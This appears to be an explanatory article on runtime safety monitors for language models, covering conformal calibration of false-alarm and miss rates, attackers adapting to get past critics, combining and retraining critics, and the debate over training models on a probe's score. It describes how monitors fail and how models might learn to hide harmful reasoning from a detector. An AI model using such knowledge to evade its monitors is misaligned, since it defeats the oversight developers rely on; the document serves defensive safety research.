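Operators want a guarantee about how a monitor will perform on future traffic, as well as a score on past data. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal risk control to provide such a guarantee. Its monitor checks a safety score at every step of a reply and raises a flag the first time the score falls below a threshold λ. The scores in the experiments came from separate models, but the method works with any score, including one from a probe.

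To limit false alarms, the operator collects *n* safe replies that played no part in training, called calibration cases. Each case has a loss of 1 if the monitor flags it at any step and 0 if it doesn't. For each possible threshold, the operator calculates the average loss *R*(λ), then picks the highest threshold that satisfies

*n* / (*n* + 1) × *R*(λ) + 1 / (*n* + 1) ≤ ε

Here ε is the highest false alarm rate the operator will accept. With 999 calibration cases and a target of 5%, the condition becomes

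0.999 × *R*(λ) + 0.001 ≤ 0.05

so *R*(λ) can be at most 49/999, or about 4.9%. The monitor may flag up to 49 of the 999 safe replies. The same limit applies to any loss between 0 and 1 that never falls as the threshold rises. An operator could, for instance, count a short delay as 0.2 and a blocked reply as 1, and the total loss could then be at most 49.

The limit is 49 because the formula counts the new reply as a false alarm in advance. If the monitor flags at most 49 of the 999 known replies, it flags at most 50 of the 1,000 replies once the new one is included. If the new reply is equally likely to be any of those 1,000, its chance of being a false alarm is at most 50 in 1,000, or 5%.

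This guarantee holds on average over all possible calibration sets, but some sets can produce a threshold whose actual false alarm rate is above 5%. Schirmer and colleagues therefore also test a stricter version, in which the rate stays within the limit for all but a chosen share of calibration sets. Gao uses this stricter kind of threshold, which with 999 cases and 95% confidence would allow 38 flags instead of 49.

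The stricter version, Gao's, also needs more data. For a 5% target, it needs at least 59 safe cases to set a threshold, while the average version needs 19. A monitor with a true false alarm rate of 5% has a slightly more than 5% chance of flagging none of 58 independent safe cases, so 58 isn't quite enough for 95% confidence. One of Gao's experiments, with an agent that used a web browser, had only 23 safe cases. The method therefore set no threshold, and the monitor's false alarm rate was zero only because it never raised a flag.

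That monitor still satisfied its limit on false alarms, because the limit applies only to safe cases. It doesn't guarantee that the monitor will catch harmful ones. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary of Schirmer and colleagues' work, reports that with false alarms limited to 20%, the monitor caught almost 99.5% of harmful outputs in FineHarm but only 32% of harmful conversations in a collection of attacks on an Anthropic model. False alarms stayed under control in both. The researchers note that a monitor is limited by the quality of the scores it uses. The FineHarm scores came from a model trained on that dataset, while the other scores came from Llama Guard, which had no such training.

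An operator can instead limit the share of harmful replies that the monitor misses, by calibrating it on unsafe replies. Schirmer and colleagues know of no earlier monitor for language models that guarantees such a limit. Missing fewer harmful replies requires a higher threshold, which also flags more safe ones.

### When the next case is different

Both guarantees assume that future cases resemble the calibration cases, so that the new reply really could be any one of the 1,000. Adaptation breaks this assumption most directly for misses. Suppose an operator calibrates on known attacks and the critic misses 5% of them. Half of the attackers then switch to a kind of request that it misses 60% of the time. The miss rate becomes

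0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 60% = 32.5%

The operator's calculation was correct for the earlier attacks, but half of the attackers no longer use them. The guarantee on false alarms might still hold, because the attackers changed only the harmful cases. If it does, an operator who monitors only the false alarm rate would not notice that the attacks had changed.

A guaranteed limit on a critic's false alarm rate can also fail when nobody is trying to defeat the critic. In Gao's experiment with planted instructions, the calibration data put the rate below 8.9% with 95% confidence, but the critic raised false alarms in 14 of 75 harmless test cases, or 18.7%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, a result that bad would have had less than a 0.2% chance, so the two sets almost certainly differed.

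A low average false alarm rate can also hide a higher rate in one group of users. When Gao set a 5% limit on false alarms for a monitor that read only text, it flagged 2.7% of harmless cases overall but 14.3% of those involving the messaging program Slack. The Slack figure comes from only two false alarms, so its exact value means little, but a guarantee about the overall rate wouldn't rule out such a gap.

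*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation* studies statistical tests that warn operators when a classifier's scores no longer resemble those from calibration, and a way to recalibrate by giving more weight to cases that have become more common. Suppose a critic flags 10% of harmless coding requests and 2% of other harmless requests. If coding grows from 10% to 30% of traffic, the overall false alarm rate rises from 2.8% to 4.4%. The operator can estimate the new rate from the original calibration cases by counting each coding case three times and each other case 7/9 times.

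This correction works only for kinds of request already in the calibration data, because a new kind of attack has no earlier cases to reweight. The warning tests can also miss new attacks, because attacks are a small part of traffic. If 100 conversations in a million are harmful and attackers alter all 100 to avoid the critic, the overall distribution of scores will barely change.

### Combining and retraining critics

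The main defences help against different pressures:

| Defence | Users who look for misses | Training on the critic's score | Changes in ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critics with different errors | Helps, unless users can defeat them together | Helps if training uses only some of them | Helps if the change affects only some of them |
| Frequent retraining | Helps once the team finds the misses | Can keep the score informative | Helps if the team has recent labelled data |
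| Keeping the score out of training | No direct effect | Removes the pressure | No direct effect |

Suppose each of two critics misses 10% of attacks and their errors are independent. If a flag from either one counts as a detection, only 1% of attacks get past both. If attackers find requests that always get past one critic, the other still catches 90% of them. Using two critics also produces more false alarms, since two critics that each flag 1% of harmless cases can flag almost 2% between them.

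Claude's probe and text classifier made partly independent errors on fixed examples, but their errors could overlap more once someone tries to evade both. The example also assumes that both critics read everything, which isn't true in a cascade.

Adding more critics of the same kind may not help much. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), several probes together did only slightly better than a single probe when researchers used their scores in training. The experiment covered one kind of harm in a model with 1 billion parameters, but the result makes sense because similar probes reading the same activations are likely to share weaknesses. Combining an activation probe with a classifier that reads text seems more promising.

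There is some direct evidence that retraining helps. In *Adversarial Training Makes Scheming Monitors Harder to Evade*, Merkelbach and Hobbhahn (2026) retrained a monitor on examples of concealed misbehaviour that it had missed. The retrained monitor was substantially harder for six language models to deceive, none of which had served as the attacker in training. It was also modestly better at detecting misbehaviour in unfamiliar data. The monitor reads text, so a critic that reads activations may not benefit as much. The six attackers included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which are much less capable than the best models now available.

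Retraining the critic is a limited defence because a team can train only on the failures it knows about, and a user who finds a way past the critic has good reason not to report it.

Gao points out that a guarantee for one critic doesn't cover a series of critics that a team keeps adapting. If a team releases a new critic every week for a year, each with 95% confidence that its false alarm rate is below 5%, then on average up to 2.6 of the 52 critics could exceed that limit, even if traffic never changes. To have 95% confidence that all 52 stay within it, the team can use a simple correction that divides the 5% chance of error equally among the critics. Each critic then needs at least 136 harmless calibration cases instead of 59, and the team has to collect new ones every week.

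### Should developers train on a critic's score?

The argument for training a model on a critic's score is that ordinary training scores only what the model writes. The model could learn to write answers that look honest without becoming honest, especially if it can tell when it is being trained. A critic that reads activations might detect the difference, so its score could be used to reward the model for being honest.

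The Zurich and Tübingen researchers found some support for this when they kept updating their probes as the main model changed. They measured Qwen3-14B's honesty by checking whether it contradicted its stated beliefs under pressure. Its score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe, with little or no loss of general ability.

They also used the method on two smaller models that lacked refusal training or had lost its effects. Both then gave fewer harmful answers but rarely refused outright. When asked how to make a bomb, one said that a "bomb" is a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Many other replies were garbled. A critic's score can penalise a harmful answer without specifying what a good answer would be.

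Opponents of this approach say it could ruin the tool developers need to check the model. Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) quotes two well-known versions of this objection. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, argued that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly produces better thoughts and partly produces bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, calls training on such a detector "the most forbidden technique" because developers rely on the detector to find out when a model is misbehaving.

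Byrnes agrees with them about ordinary language models but sees a possible exception in the human brain. People can feel bad because they believe that a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's reward system seems to respond to beliefs. Byrnes argues that rewards change what people want, while their beliefs come from a separate process of learning to predict the world. The reward therefore doesn't directly teach the brain to hide its beliefs. Language models don't have this separation. Byrnes later added that even in a system with it, a plan that happened to avoid the detector would earn more reward and become more common.

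Harm and dishonesty remained detectable in the Zurich and Tübingen experiments, which is the best reply to the objection. The researchers fitted new linear probes after training. For harmfulness, the AUROC was 0.88 and 0.89 before training and 0.85 to 0.90 after. For dishonesty, it was 0.99 before and 0.98 to 0.99 after. This is somewhat surprising, because constantly updating the probes during training could have led the models to represent the information in a way that no probe could detect.

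However, the main check used new examples from the datasets used to train the probes, not the trained models' own replies. It shows that the models still represent harmful and harmless text differently, but is weaker evidence that a critic would catch any harmful replies the models still write. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, whether probes kept working depended on the training method, so one good result may not carry over to another system.

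These results justify more research, but they come from models with at most 14 billion parameters. For now, using a model's only critic in its training seems unwise. Keeping a separate critic out of training would be safer, although training that fools one probe might also fool a similar one.

Developers who want to keep a critic separate from training also have to be careful about using its scores to choose between models. If a developer trains ten versions of a model and releases the one with the best score, the critic has influenced the released model even though its score was never part of the training objective. Choosing among ten versions exerts far less pressure than thousands of training steps, but doing this for every release would gradually make the score less trustworthy.

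Developers can also make a model easier to monitor without using any monitor's score. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes training that rewards a model when its written reasoning is informative about its final output. In models whose reasoning had not already become harder to monitor, this helped both text monitors and probes predict unsafe replies. The method is an attractive alternative to training on a critic's score because it avoids the most direct incentive for a model to evade that critic.

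### Measurements that are still missing

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood. For critics that read activations, one of the most useful missing figures is how long a retrained critic keeps working once people start trying to evade it again. Suppose users need ten days to find a way past each new critic, and the team needs another five days to notice and release a replacement. Users could then evade the critic for five days in every 15, or a third of the time. Cutting the team's response to two days would reduce that to a sixth.

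The effort needed to beat a critic is a better measure of its strength than time alone, because a critic that nobody attacks can last for years. A test would record the hours of skilled work, the number of attempts and the amount of feedback that attackers needed, and would be repeated after each update. If the required effort rises with each round, retraining is making the critic stronger, but if it stays the same, the team is only replacing old gaps with new ones. Claude's bounty programme recorded attempts and estimated hours, but one vulnerability is too few to show a trend.

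Tests of combined critics should also measure how often both critics fail after attackers have had a chance to study the whole system. For models trained on a critic's score, the most useful test would be to check whether an independent critic catches the harmful replies that remain.

The miss rate in live traffic is especially hard to measure. If a critic misses ten harmful conversations in every million, a team that reads 10,000 unflagged conversations at random has only about a 10% chance of finding one. Reading the conversations that a different critic rates as suspicious would find more, but not those that both critics miss.
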